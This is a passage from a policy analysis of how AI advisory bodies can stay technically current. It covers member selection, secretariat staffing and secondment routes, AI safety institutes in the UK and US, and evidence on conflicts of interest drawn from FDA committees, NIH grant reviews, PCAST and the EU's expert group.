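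According to Finkbeiner's *JASON past present and future* (2011), a self-appointed management invites JASON's members, who stay as long as they like unless it asks them to leave. She contrasts this with groups such as Britain's Blackett Group, where government sponsors help choose the members, who typically leave after a few years. Physics Today's *Exploring JASON's past, present, and future* (2011) reported that JASON had 30 to 40 members, who met for six weeks each summer, and that its incoming head had belonged for 14 years. He said the biggest problem was attendance, because many members had other obligations and came only now and then. Without fixed terms, members who rarely attend can keep their seats.

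The benefit is independence. The Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Abides* (2020) argues that no administration can skew JASON's studies by appointing political allies to the group, as the first Trump administration had done with the Defense Business Board. But JASON still needs a sponsor to pay for its studies. According to the Nautilus Institute, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ended its contract with JASON in March 2002 after 42 years, and JASON found another Pentagon sponsor by June. In 2019 a senior Pentagon official refused to renew that sponsorship. The agency responsible for nuclear weapons took over temporarily, Congress ordered the Pentagon to keep using JASON, and the House added $3 million for the group's overheads when the Pentagon requested no money for them.

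Self-selection could suit frontier AI because working researchers are more likely than a minister to know who is doing the best work this year. But they are also likely to know people who think as they do, and in a field with deep disagreements about risk, a founding group of friends could leave out a whole school of thought. JASON did broaden over time, and a biochemist took over as its head in 2011, but that was half a century after it began.

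### The reactor-safety committee

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) has given American regulators independent advice on nuclear safety under a statutory mandate since 1957. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) appoints up to 15 members for four-year terms. It fills seats as they become vacant, so each advertisement can describe a particular gap in the committee's expertise. The Federal Register's *Request for Qualified Candidates for Appointment to the Advisory Committee* (2026) sought one person who understood new technologies such as reactors cooled by gas, liquid metal or molten salt. A screening panel recommends candidates with input from the committee, and the NRC decides whom to appoint.

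Serving on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) takes about 100 days a year, roughly twelve times the commitment for Britain's AI Council. That allows much deeper work but probably rules out most people with a demanding research job. The ten members on the commission's *ACRS Membership* page, last reviewed in August 2025, each had at least 25 years of experience, and six had 40 or more. Several were consultants or had retired from their main careers.

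The NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Membership Balance Plan* aims for a mix of new and experienced members and normally allows no more than three terms, or twelve years. Some members reach a third term. The NRC's *ACRS Names Four New Members* (2016) reports that Walter Kirchner and Matthew Sunseri joined in June 2016, and Nuclear News' *NRC appoints new members to ACRS* (2024) reports that the NRC reappointed both in August 2024. If everyone on a ten-seat committee served three full terms, it would add fewer than one new member a year, and the average sitting member would have served six years.

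Emche, Greenwald and colleagues (2023) argue in *Improving the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* that members serve too long. They found four of about ten members in a third or fourth term, and recommend a limit of two terms except in rare cases. Six of the ten had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology or had ties to it. Some members held such strong views on their own subjects that Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff deferred to them too much on those subjects. Many interviewees said that decades-old experience did not help in fast-moving areas such as computing and digital controls, and Emche and colleagues recommend recruiting a few people straight from industry for these areas. For AI, they suggest looking outside the nuclear industry altogether and relaxing the experience requirements.

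Even with this long service, most interviewees thought the members were well informed and conscientious. Reactors change far more slowly than AI models, so a nuclear engineer's knowledge can stay useful through twelve years on a committee, while a machine-learning researcher's probably cannot.

That advantage may be shrinking. In November 2026 the NRC announced a rule that focuses the committee's reviews on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" reactor technologies, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The rule will take effect 75 days after publication unless the agency receives significant adverse comments. The committee's experienced members will then spend more of their time on designs that nobody has much experience with.

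The committee gets fresh knowledge without giving up seats through a fellowship programme, required by law, that assigns scientists and engineers to particular tasks for two years. An AI advisory body could do the same with people who test models for a living. They would do the technical work, while longer-serving members supplied judgment and institutional memory.

Emche and colleagues offer weak evidence that long tenure can do harm. They interviewed more than 35 people, including current and former members, former commissioners and others who deal with the committee. The group behind the report, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, promotes advanced reactors and wants shorter reviews. The report does not compare the advice of long-serving and newer members, so it cannot show that a two-term limit would improve the advice. The accounts of JASON don't measure this either.

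The ACRS would be a good place to study the question. The NRC's *Committee Membership Lists Since 1957* give the membership year by year, and the law requires the committee to make its reports on licence applications public, except for classified material. A researcher could compare the members' average length of service in each year with how quickly the committee raised problems that later turned out to be serious.

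## Staffing the secretariat and using industry secondees

An advisory body's members do a fairly small share of its work. NAIAC's charter provides for two full-time staff, who would work about 440 days a year between them. That is nearly three times as many days as all the members of Britain's AI Council together owed it. If a government can bring in only one person who tested a model last month, that person may well be more useful in the secretariat than as a member.

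### What the secretariat does

The secretariat collects evidence, chooses which papers go to members, invites speakers, drafts the advice and chases departments for answers. A member who gives two days a quarter has little time to look beyond those papers. Large language models were missing from the AI Council's agenda in September 2022. The omission need not have been deliberate, since officials who rarely use the models may see no reason to include them.

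NAIAC's charter puts the committee's cost at $750,000 a year. In-house technical institutes are far larger. The AI Security Institute's June 2026 job advertisement, *Director AISI*, lists about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had about $15 million for 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. That is about twenty times NAIAC's budget.

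A secretariat of two needs someone who knows which teams have tested AI models and can tell when a claim in a draft is a year out of date. It does not need to test models itself, and is too small to do so.

### Routes for bringing in practitioners

Governments can hire practitioners outright, borrow them from another employer, let an outside funder pay for them, or share their time.

| Route | Legal basis | Usual length | Who pays | Afterwards |
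|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hire, UK AI Security Institute | Civil service appointment | Three years expected for the director | The department | Standard rules restrict some outside jobs |
| US Tech Force | Temporary federal employment | Two years | The agency | A company may or may not take its employee back |
| US Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Agreement between the agency and the home employer | Up to two years, extendable to four | The two employers negotiate | The person returns to the home employer |
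| UK secondment | Agreement between the department and the home employer | Varies | The agreement settles it | The person returns to the home employer |
| Outside-funded fellowship | Depends on the host office | One to two years | Often the funder | No guaranteed job |
| Part-time post | In the US, "special government employee" status | Up to 130 days in any 365 | The agency, or nobody | The person never left their other job |

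Direct hiring is the simplest of these, but pay is a problem. The AI Security Institute pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. The advertised range for the director was £100,000 to £162,500, so a senior engineer can earn more than a newly appointed director. These salaries cannot match the companies' offers, but they probably only have to be high enough for people who already want the work to afford to take it.

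A direct hire stays up to date only if the job involves running current models, as it does at an institute that has access to them. In a two-person secretariat, a former engineer could be out of touch within a year or so.

#### The US Tech Force

In December 2025 the Trump administration launched the US Tech Force to bring technologists into federal agencies for two years at a time. Nextgov's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025) reported that the administration wanted a first cohort of about 1,000, potentially starting in March. That was ambitious, given that the previous administration's AI Talent Surge hired about 250 people in a year and the US Digital Corps, a similar programme, had 70 fellows in its 2024 cohort, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*.

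The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, was supposed to save time in Tech Force hiring by assessing every applicant once. Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025) describes how agencies then hire from OPM's shared list. By May 2026 OPM had hired about 200 people, but only 10 had started work. About 60 were at work in June and about 500 in mid-November, half the target, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

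In the spring, most of the delay came after selection. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, complained of lengthy onboarding. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's programme for approving cloud services, wrote that veterans' preference in federal hiring had also made recruitment difficult, in a post that led to him being placed on administrative leave.

Hiring delays matter more in AI than in most fields. At the pace METR measured from 2019 to 2025, the length of tasks that models can handle nearly doubles in six months and grows roughly tenfold over a two-year posting. A recruit who waits six months to start will already have some outdated knowledge. Postings of six to twelve months would suit AI better, but they make sense only if vetting takes weeks.

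The Tech Force would probably help an AI advisory body less than its size suggests. It looks mainly for people early in their careers. From companies, it mostly wants a small number of managers, who become full-time federal employees under federal ethics rules, according to FedScoop. Each company decides whether to take its people back afterwards. Partner companies also nominate employees for the programme and help its alumni move into private-sector work, according to OPM. MeriTalk's *OPM Launches US Tech Force to Recruit Early Career Talent* reports that OPM plans a job fair for members who finish their two years.

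#### Loans, fellowships and part-time posts

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 fits an advisory body's needs better. It lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state and local governments, and eligible non-profits, but not from companies. The person can stay on the home employer's payroll, and the agency can repay all, some or none of the salary. A federal committee could therefore use the Act to borrow a machine-learning professor, or a researcher from a non-profit such as METR if an agency certified the non-profit as eligible, but not an engineer from OpenAI.

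That exclusion removes the most direct conflict of interest, but it also rules out the people who see unreleased models. Seconding researchers from testing organisations seems a reasonable compromise, since some of them work with several companies' models and could return to that work after the secondment with a better idea of what officials need to know.

In 2023, the two co-founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on how to govern new technology, joined the AI taskforce at Britain's science department on secondment to develop tests of models' social effects.

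In a fellowship, an outside body recruits the staff and often pays them. In Washington, the Horizon Fellowship places specialists in AI and other technologies in government offices and think tanks for up to two years, with money from the philanthropy now called Coefficient Giving. Fellowships cost the host office little, but the funder decides which kinds of expert are available for free. A fellow who drafts a committee's papers may influence those papers more than a member does, so a secretariat should disclose who pays its fellows just as it discloses members' interests.

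Part-time posts avoid the problem of return. Someone who spends three days a week in a laboratory and one in a secretariat is unlikely to fall behind. But if a company owns the laboratory, the conflict of interest lasts as long as the post does, so academics and staff of independent testing groups are the easier choice.

### From the Frontier AI Taskforce to the AI Security Institute

Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce started much faster than the Tech Force, but on a smaller scale. When its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, arrived in June 2023, the science department (DSIT) had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join in April and had three years' experience in the field. Eleven weeks after Hogarth arrived, the team had "over 50 years of collective experience", according to DSIT's first progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*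 (2023).

Total years of experience can make a team look more expert than it is. Seventeen people with three years each would total 51, and so would three people with seventeen years each, who might have learned most of what they know on models that nobody uses any more. The recruits did come from relevant organisations, including DeepMind, Microsoft and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety.

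The Taskforce hired this quickly under the same Treasury controls, conflict-of-interest policy and leaving rules as the rest of the department. Its advantages were the prime minister's backing, an initial £100 million and promises of deep access to the leading companies' models. Its director, Ollie Ilott, came from the prime minister's private office and had a reputation for building teams.

It also let people keep their other jobs. Yarin Gal became research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford, and David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, helped plan the research. Outside groups also helped, including ARC Evals, which later became METR. An advisory body could copy these part-time and partnership arrangements at very little cost, even though it can't expect a prime minister's personal attention or £100 million.

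In November 2023 the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and in February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Its technical staff grew from one person to more than 100 in about three years. In May 2026 the New York Times put the whole staff at roughly 100, but an advertisement from the institute a few weeks later gave twice that number. The newspaper may have counted only technical staff.

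Changes in leadership are easier to trace than turnover among researchers. Ilott left in 2025 to become the department's interim director general for AI. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, replaced him as interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. By November 2026 the institute had two new directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The June advertisement included a commitment of at least three years, but only as an expectation.

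Some of these staff changes moved knowledge further into government. Ilott now leads a new AI Taskforce in the Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, became the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025, and then the institute's vice-chair and the Taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

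Reorganisation also threatens continuity. The Burnham government disbanded the institute's parent department in summer 2026. According to Computer Weekly, Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a change takes twelve months, or about three generations of frontier models. In October the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

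### The American centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Congress gives it $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Transformer also counts $5 million a year from a $10 million loan spread over two years, so it puts British funding at almost six times the American level. Both comparisons imply that the British institute spends roughly $80 million to $90 million a year, so the £360 million that The New York Times reports presumably covers several years.

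Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff, which would mean the American centre has at most about 65. The American centre does have talented staff, including Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models.

Its leadership has been much less stable. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over as head. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. The centre still had no permanent leader in November. Burns's quick removal probably does more than the salary to deter people from leaving a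 laboratory for government.

NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on 30 September 2026, lists six teams, none of which was hiring. One team also takes researchers through a National Academies associateship programme with two application rounds a year. The centre expects staff to work in person in Washington or San Francisco and employs only US citizens, which excludes a large part of the field. The British institute, by contrast, has an American in charge of the team that attacks models' safeguards.

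### Borrowing an institute's knowledge

An advisory body with access to an institute like these can get far more current evidence than its members could produce themselves. In April 2026 the British institute was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and it published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. An advisory body could ask institute staff to brief every meeting, borrow one of them for its secretariat, or send the institute questions to test.

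It would still not see everything. The institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, and the companies do not tell it how they train their top models. Advisers without security clearance might therefore get little more than the published findings.

The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to see the institute in July 2026 for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. It waited almost two months for a reply, which proposed a date when Parliament was in recess. An advisory body has less authority than a Commons committee, so its charter should give it a right to briefings and set a deadline for answers.

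The greater harm is to the body's independence. Ministers influence what an institute researches, which shapes what its advisers know. When the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the British institute's name, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), told a Commons committee that the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. Advisers who took all their evidence from the institute would hear much more about those risks than about, for example, jobs.

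Ministers could also mistake repeated advice for independent confirmation. The British institute already writes to the prime minister directly, and its vice-chair advises the government's AI Taskforce. If an outside council gives the same advice based on the same tests, it adds its members' judgment but no new evidence. The council should say which of its findings rest on the institute's work and check the important ones with an outside tester.

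In the United States, lines of authority are becoming less clear. The administration planned to move three of CAISSI's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report to it informally. Critics feared that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money.

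CAISSI stopped publishing its assessments of some models in June, although NIST still issues its draft guidance for public comment. The president has commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, and CAISSI would be the council's obvious source of test results. If the council relies on CAISSI, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the council's conclusions are its own, because its main evidence will come from officials who answer to the White House and from assessments that nobody outside government can read.

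Lending staff is probably the safest way for an institute to share its knowledge. A tester who spends six months in the secretariat can explain what the institute's results mean and where they are weak, then return to testing before their knowledge goes out of date. During that time the tester should report to the advisory body's chair, who should also write their appraisal, so that they can criticise the institute in a draft without risking their career.

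## Limiting conflicts of interest and capture

An advisory body that wants current knowledge of frontier models has to rely on people who have it, and they bring some of their own interests. A conflict of interest is a financial or professional stake that advice could affect. Capture is the gradual shift of a public body's judgment towards the interests or outlook of those it advises on. It is harder to spot than a conflict of interest and can happen without any member acting improperly.

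### How interests reach the advice

Most conflict-of-interest rules cover direct financial interests, such as a salary, shares, consulting fees or a research contract, because these are the easiest to define.

An adviser who hopes for a later job at an AI company has nothing to declare. Dardari (2026), in *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, calls the movement of officials into AI companies a tool that the industry uses to get lax regulation and lucrative contracts. She writes for the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against such moves, and her subject is officials rather than part-time advisers. But an adviser who might want a multimillion-dollar job at one of these companies next year has the same reason to be agreeable to them. A professor whose doctoral students mostly go on to work at three AI companies has a weaker form of the same incentive.

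Dependence on company data can create a conflict of interest even for people with no financial stake. An outside expert who wants to study an unreleased model needs the developer's permission, and will need it again for the next model. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence behind one of its assessments, but an adviser who gets similar access informally may have no report in which to disclose such limits.

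Shared outlook is the hardest source of capture to regulate because it looks like expertise. People who trained together and read the same papers tend to agree on which questions are serious. In industry, they may take for granted that faster progress is good and that companies should be the ones to test their own products.

Philanthropic money can have a similar effect. Coefficient Giving, the philanthropy behind the Horizon Fellowship, is also one of the largest funders of research on catastrophic risks from AI. A government could keep every company employee off a panel and still fill it with people whose institutes depend on that one funder's grants. Such a panel would probably notice loss-of-control risks early, but it might be slow to notice harm to jobs or to admit that a frontier risk had been overstated. A foundation does not usually profit from the advice as a company does, but panel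 members can still share its outlook.

A parallel in medicine is industry money that goes to an adviser's organisation rather than to the adviser. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined these representatives on the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Some are active in advocacy groups that drug companies fund. The FDA has paid less attention to those ties than to committee scientists' own ties to industry.

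### Votes on drugs

The FDA's drug committees offer the best measurements of bias, because outside experts vote in public on named products.

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, reviewed transcripts of 221 meetings that 16 of these committees held from 2001 to 2004. At least one voting expert declared a financial conflict at 73% of the meetings. Members recused themselves (withdrew from a matter in which they had a conflict) in only about 1% of their appearances.

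Seventy-six of the meetings held a yes-or-no vote on a particular drug. Experts with any conflict were about 10% more likely than their colleagues to vote for the drug (a relative risk of 1.10, with a 95% interval from 1.03 to 1.17). That estimate uses only 23 of the meetings, since the others were unanimous or had no conflicts to compare. Excluding the conflicted experts' votes would have made the margin less favorable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favorable at eight, but it would not have changed the result of any vote.

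The clearest effect came from ties to a competitor of the company whose drug was under review (1.20). Surprisingly, experts with these ties tended to favor the drug. Lurie and colleagues suggest that a tie to any drug company may reflect a generally friendly attitude to the industry. They had only 11 usable meetings for ties to the company itself, too few to show anything.

Conflicts of interest that have only a small average effect on votes can still change the result when a vote is close. In 2005, a committee voted on whether three painkillers should stay on the market. Experts who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour, against 56% for experts without conflicts. Without the conflicted votes, the committee would have recommended withdrawing two of the three drugs.

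Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, had far more data: 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. The results depended on the kind of tie:

| Member's tie | Odds ratio for voting with the sponsor | If a member with no ties would be split 50–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Only to the drug's sponsor | 1.49 | 60% in favour |
| To the sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 (not significant) | 54% in favour |
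| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% in favour |

The last column converts the odds ratios into percentages. On these figures, loyalty to a single company causes most of the harm, especially when the company has already asked the expert for advice.

In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, Cooper and Golec (2019) found a weak link between members' ties and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, and a negative link under a broader definition. Characteristics such as a member's level of expertise explained the votes better than either measure of conflict. They also report that after Congress in effect excluded conflicted members, the average expertise of members fell sharply and votes for approval increased, which Congress presumably did not intend.

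The research on conflicts of interest also has ties to interested parties. Lurie's study came from Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure. The Searle Civil Justice Institute, which was funded by a former head of the drug company GD Searle, held a briefing on an earlier report by Golec on the subject, according to Zuckerman in *FDA Panels*. These ties don't make the numbers wrong, but they are a reason to prefer findings that both camps would accept.

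*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a review of 18 studies by Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, found mixed evidence on how financial ties relate to members' votes. The evidence was consistent for members of the public who spoke at meetings, where those with financial ties had three to six times the odds of testifying in the drug's favour. Much of this could be selection, because a company will pay the travel costs of a patient who already likes its drug, but the committee hears a skewed sample either way.

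### How far this carries over to AI

The FDA figures give good reason to think the problem exists in AI, but three differences make them a poor guide to its size.

An AI advisory body usually agrees on a text rather than voting on a product, so a bias would show up in the choice of topics and in the wording, where nobody can count it.

Conflicts of interest in AI also differ from those in drug approval. When advisers consider whether to approve one company's drug, ties to several competing companies may roughly cancel out, as they seem to in Pham-Kanter's data. But licensing frontier models would burden every developer, so each tie to a developer would give an adviser another reason to object. Seating all the main companies on a council therefore balances interests on questions about one company, but not on questions about the whole industry.

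The financial interests also differ in size. Among the FDA's experts, 19% of consulting arrangements were worth more than $10,000, whereas some AI advisers own companies. The drug studies don't show whether a stake a million times larger has much more effect or about the same.

### Reviewers who know too much

Danielle Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017) is more useful on shared outlook. Li studied the committees of scientists that score grant applications for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work. The committees have permanent and temporary members. Her appendix compares applicants cited by the same total number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent ones. These applicants were similar in quality, so any difference in their scores probably comes from who was on the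 committee.

Close reviewers favoured their own area, but they were also better at predicting which projects would be highly cited. On balance, their knowledge slightly outweighed their bias. Excluding them from the committees would have lowered the average quality of funded projects by about 3%, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017).

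This is the best evidence that a government loses something when it insists on neutral experts. But 3% is small, and citations tend to overstate it, since a popular subfield produces both the reviewers and the citations. The NIH also spreads its decisions over many committees with different allegiances, so some of the biases offset each other. A government has only one AI council, so if most of its members share an outlook, no other committee will correct for it.

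The reviewers in Li's study also had no product at stake. The result therefore supports appointing someone whose research is close to a frontier laboratory's work, but it gives much less support for appointing the laboratory's chief executive.

### PCAST's first thirteen

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) is the main outside body that advises the American president on science. Trump re-established it by executive order in January 2025, and the White House announced its first 13 members on 25 March 2026 (White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026)).

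Nearly all the members are technology executives or investors, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Lisa Su of its rival AMD, the Google co-founder Sergey Brin, Michael Dell, and Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of the software company Oracle. Marc Andreessen and Fred Ehrsam are investors, and David Friedberg runs an investment firm. Jacob DeWitte and Bob Mumgaard run nuclear companies. John Martinis, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, is the only university scientist.

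Buntz (2026), in *Trump's first science advisors have a financial stake in AI*, found that all 13 advisors had a stake in AI. Most of these stakes are plain. Nvidia took in $216 billion last year, nearly 90% of it from data centres and AI. Oracle has an infrastructure deal with OpenAI worth more than $300 billion over five years. DeWitte's company has agreed to supply Meta's data centres with nuclear power. The claim is weakest for Martinis, who co-founded a quantum-computing start-up. Five of the members were together worth $874 billion.

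Earlier councils also had industry members, but fewer of them and in different jobs. In Trump's first term, eight of the 15 members were university scientists and only two were chief executives, according to Taylor (2026), *White House Announces PCAST Members*. The other five were chief technology officers or heads of research. Under Biden, 19 of 28 members were academics, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires*.

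Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists said that nearly every member of the council had a direct financial stake in the policies it would advise on (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *Billionaires, chip makers and one physicist*). Vaughan Cooper, an evolutionary biologist, complained that the council had no biologist. The order that created the council requires "diverse perspectives and expertise", according to AERA's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council*.

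The White House bases its case on what it wants the council to do. *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the White House science office, which called the members "the Nation's foremost luminaries in science and technology", and the council's brief on the American workforce. Co-chair Michael Kratsios said the council would look at how emerging technologies affect workers and how the country can stay ahead, and his co-chair, David Sacks, said its recommendations would ensure that America wins in AI. On that view, executives who build the technology are the natural people to ask. The White House also said that more appointments would follow, and the order allows 24 members in all.

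Kenny Evans, who studies science policy at Rice University, found the list largely unsurprising, since a PCAST usually reflects its president's priorities. Some members plainly know their subjects. Laura Greene, a physicist who served under Biden, praised Su and Martinis as outstanding, and Su, DeWitte and Mumgaard all have MIT doctorates.

The White House's new council accepts much larger conflicts of interest than earlier councils did, but probably gains less hands-on knowledge from its members. The chief executives on it, like NAIAC's 2024 recruits, probably don't spend much time testing models. The heads of research on earlier councils also had conflicts, but they were closer to the work.

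The council also has no one from several of the firms with the most advanced models, though it includes their rivals or investors. Goldman noted the absence of OpenAI's Sam Altman, of Elon Musk and of anyone from Microsoft. Anthropic has no seat either.

PCAST seats may matter less for access than critics suggest. Huang has said on a podcast that the administration is available every time he calls, according to the Revolving Door Project's *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026). But with a seat, what he wants can now reach the president as the advice of a national science council. Professional staff at a federally funded research centre write most of PCAST's reports, which is a partial check.

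Three months later Andreessen received a second advisory seat, on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon's leaders on strategy. His firm has invested billions in military technology. Stanciuc (2026), in *Marc Andreessen joins the Pentagon’s board, and the old line blurs*, reports that the appointment is legal and that his financial disclosure is not public.

### Company seats in London and Brussels

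Britain appointed people from industry to its AI Council with much less argument. Several members ran or worked for technology firms. One was Marc Warner, whose company, Faculty, sells AI services to government. In June 2023 he told the BBC that the most powerful future systems might have to be banned, so working for a company does not always make an adviser complacent about the risks of AI.

The October 2021 minutes of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's advisory board reveal little about such ties. They list twelve members by name, without employers, including Jack Clark, who had co-founded Anthropic that year. The board discussed AI assurance, meaning ways of testing and certifying AI systems, and the interim chair confirmed that there were "no new interests declared". Members' existing interests were in a separate register (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *CDEI Advisory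 Board* (2020)), which officials last updated in November 2022. Nothing in the minutes suggests that Clark steered the discussion, but a reader would have had to know who he was, or know that the register existed, to learn of his tie to Anthropic.

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people from companies, universities and civil society to a High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group published its ethics guidelines in April 2019. That month one of its members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, called them "ethics washing" in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*.

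The group, in which Metzinger counted four ethicists, had asked him and a colleague to draft "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their list included autonomous lethal weapons, state scoring of citizens, and systems that people can no longer understand or control. By his account, the chair, a former president of Nokia, gently asked whether the phrase "non-negotiable" could be removed. Then industry representatives, along with members who wanted a more positive vision, insisted on dropping the term "red lines". The published guidelines used the term "critical concerns" instead.

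This is one member's account, and he also thought the guidelines were the best in the world on their subject. Any group of 52 will soften its language to reach agreement, and not everyone who wanted softer language came from industry. In June 2019 the same group recommended a ban on mass scoring of individuals, and the EU's AI Act has since prohibited some forms of it. So the industry members at most delayed or blurred the point.

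Still, the episode shows that influence on an AI body is likely to appear in the drafting. A phrase disappeared between drafts without anyone being outvoted, and the public knows why only because one member wrote to a newspaper. The Commission's later split between the Scientific Panel and the Advisory Forum at least keeps company representatives away from the experts' drafts.

### What each safeguard stops, and what it costs

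| Safeguard | Mainly stops | Does little about | Expertise lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Hidden financial ties | Ties that members openly keep | Almost none |
| Recusal | Members advising on their own company | General policy | The best-informed member, for that item |
| Limits on waivers | Routine exceptions for conflicted members | Hope of a later job; shared outlook | Possibly a lot, if officials recruit narrowly |
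| Seat limits | A majority from one interest | Shared outlook among everyone else | Depends on who fills the seats |
| Cooling-off before joining | Loyalty to a recent employer | Shares the member still holds | A year or more of current knowledge |
| Cooling-off after leaving | Jobs as a reward | Shared outlook | People who decline to join |

#### Disclosure

In January 2002 the FDA began requiring more detail about experts' conflicts when a committee discussed a specific product. Lurie and colleagues found that compliance with the new rules approached 100%, while the rates of conflict and recusal barely changed. The rules didn't require the name of a competitor with which an expert had ties, and the share of cases in which the FDA gave that name fell from 54% before the rules to 1% afterwards. People disclose what they are asked to disclose, so an AI advisory body should ask members who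 funds their institutes as well as who pays them.

Advisers can disclose their finances to the government without disclosing them to the public. In the White House science office, which houses PCAST, 128 people filed confidential financial reports and seven filed public ones, according to the US Office of Government Ethics' *Ethics Program Inspection Report* (2025). About a third of the confidential reports that inspectors sampled for 2024 were late, some by nine months or more. Two of the late filers had conflicts that the office should have dealt with. Half of the eight new advisers who needed initial ethics training that year had not received it. Filing improved a good deal in 2025. The inspection ended before the current PCAST members joined, so it covers smaller conflicts than theirs.

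#### Recusal

American law bars advisers from taking part in a "particular matter" if they know it would directly and predictably affect their financial interests, and a standard ethics agreement published by the Office of Government Ethics (OGE) repeats this wording. The rule suits a vote on one company's drug, but most AI advice concerns general policy, and its effect on any one company is harder to predict.

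Recusal is uncommon even at the FDA. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) examined 17 meetings on opioids between 2018 and 2025. The agency issued 496 invitations to members, and 15 of them (3%) led to recusals.

Recusal would make sense when, for example, the EU's Scientific Panel considers an alert about one company's model, but it would be nearly useless on PCAST. If the council discussed export rules for AI chips, the heads of Nvidia and AMD would have to leave, and arguably most other members too.

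Recusal also removes the person who knows most about the item. A body can reduce that loss by first questioning the conflicted member as a witness, then having them leave before drafting starts.

#### Waivers

US agencies can grant a waiver that lets a conflicted member take part if the interest is too small to matter or if the need for the member's knowledge outweighs the conflict. In January 2025 the FDA gave a waiver to an expert who held between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms. The agency must publish its reasons for a waiver at least 15 days before the meeting.

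Congress capped these waivers in 2007 and lifted the cap in 2012. Lifting it was a top priority for the drug industry, according to a Medical Xpress (2013) report on an analysis by two George Washington University researchers. Together with the fall in expertise that Cooper and Golec found, the industry's opposition to the cap suggests that it made a real difference to who sat on the committees, though that opposition does not prove the cap was working.

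A cap may not have to exclude so much expertise. FDA staff told GAO in 2008 that companies wanted the same experts the agency did. GAO thought the agency could have eased the problem by searching more widely, since it relied heavily on word of mouth. Lurie and colleagues noted that seven of the 16 committees kept their conflict rate at or below 20%. A government that recruits its AI advisers through people it already knows will probably face the same shortage and attribute it to the rules.

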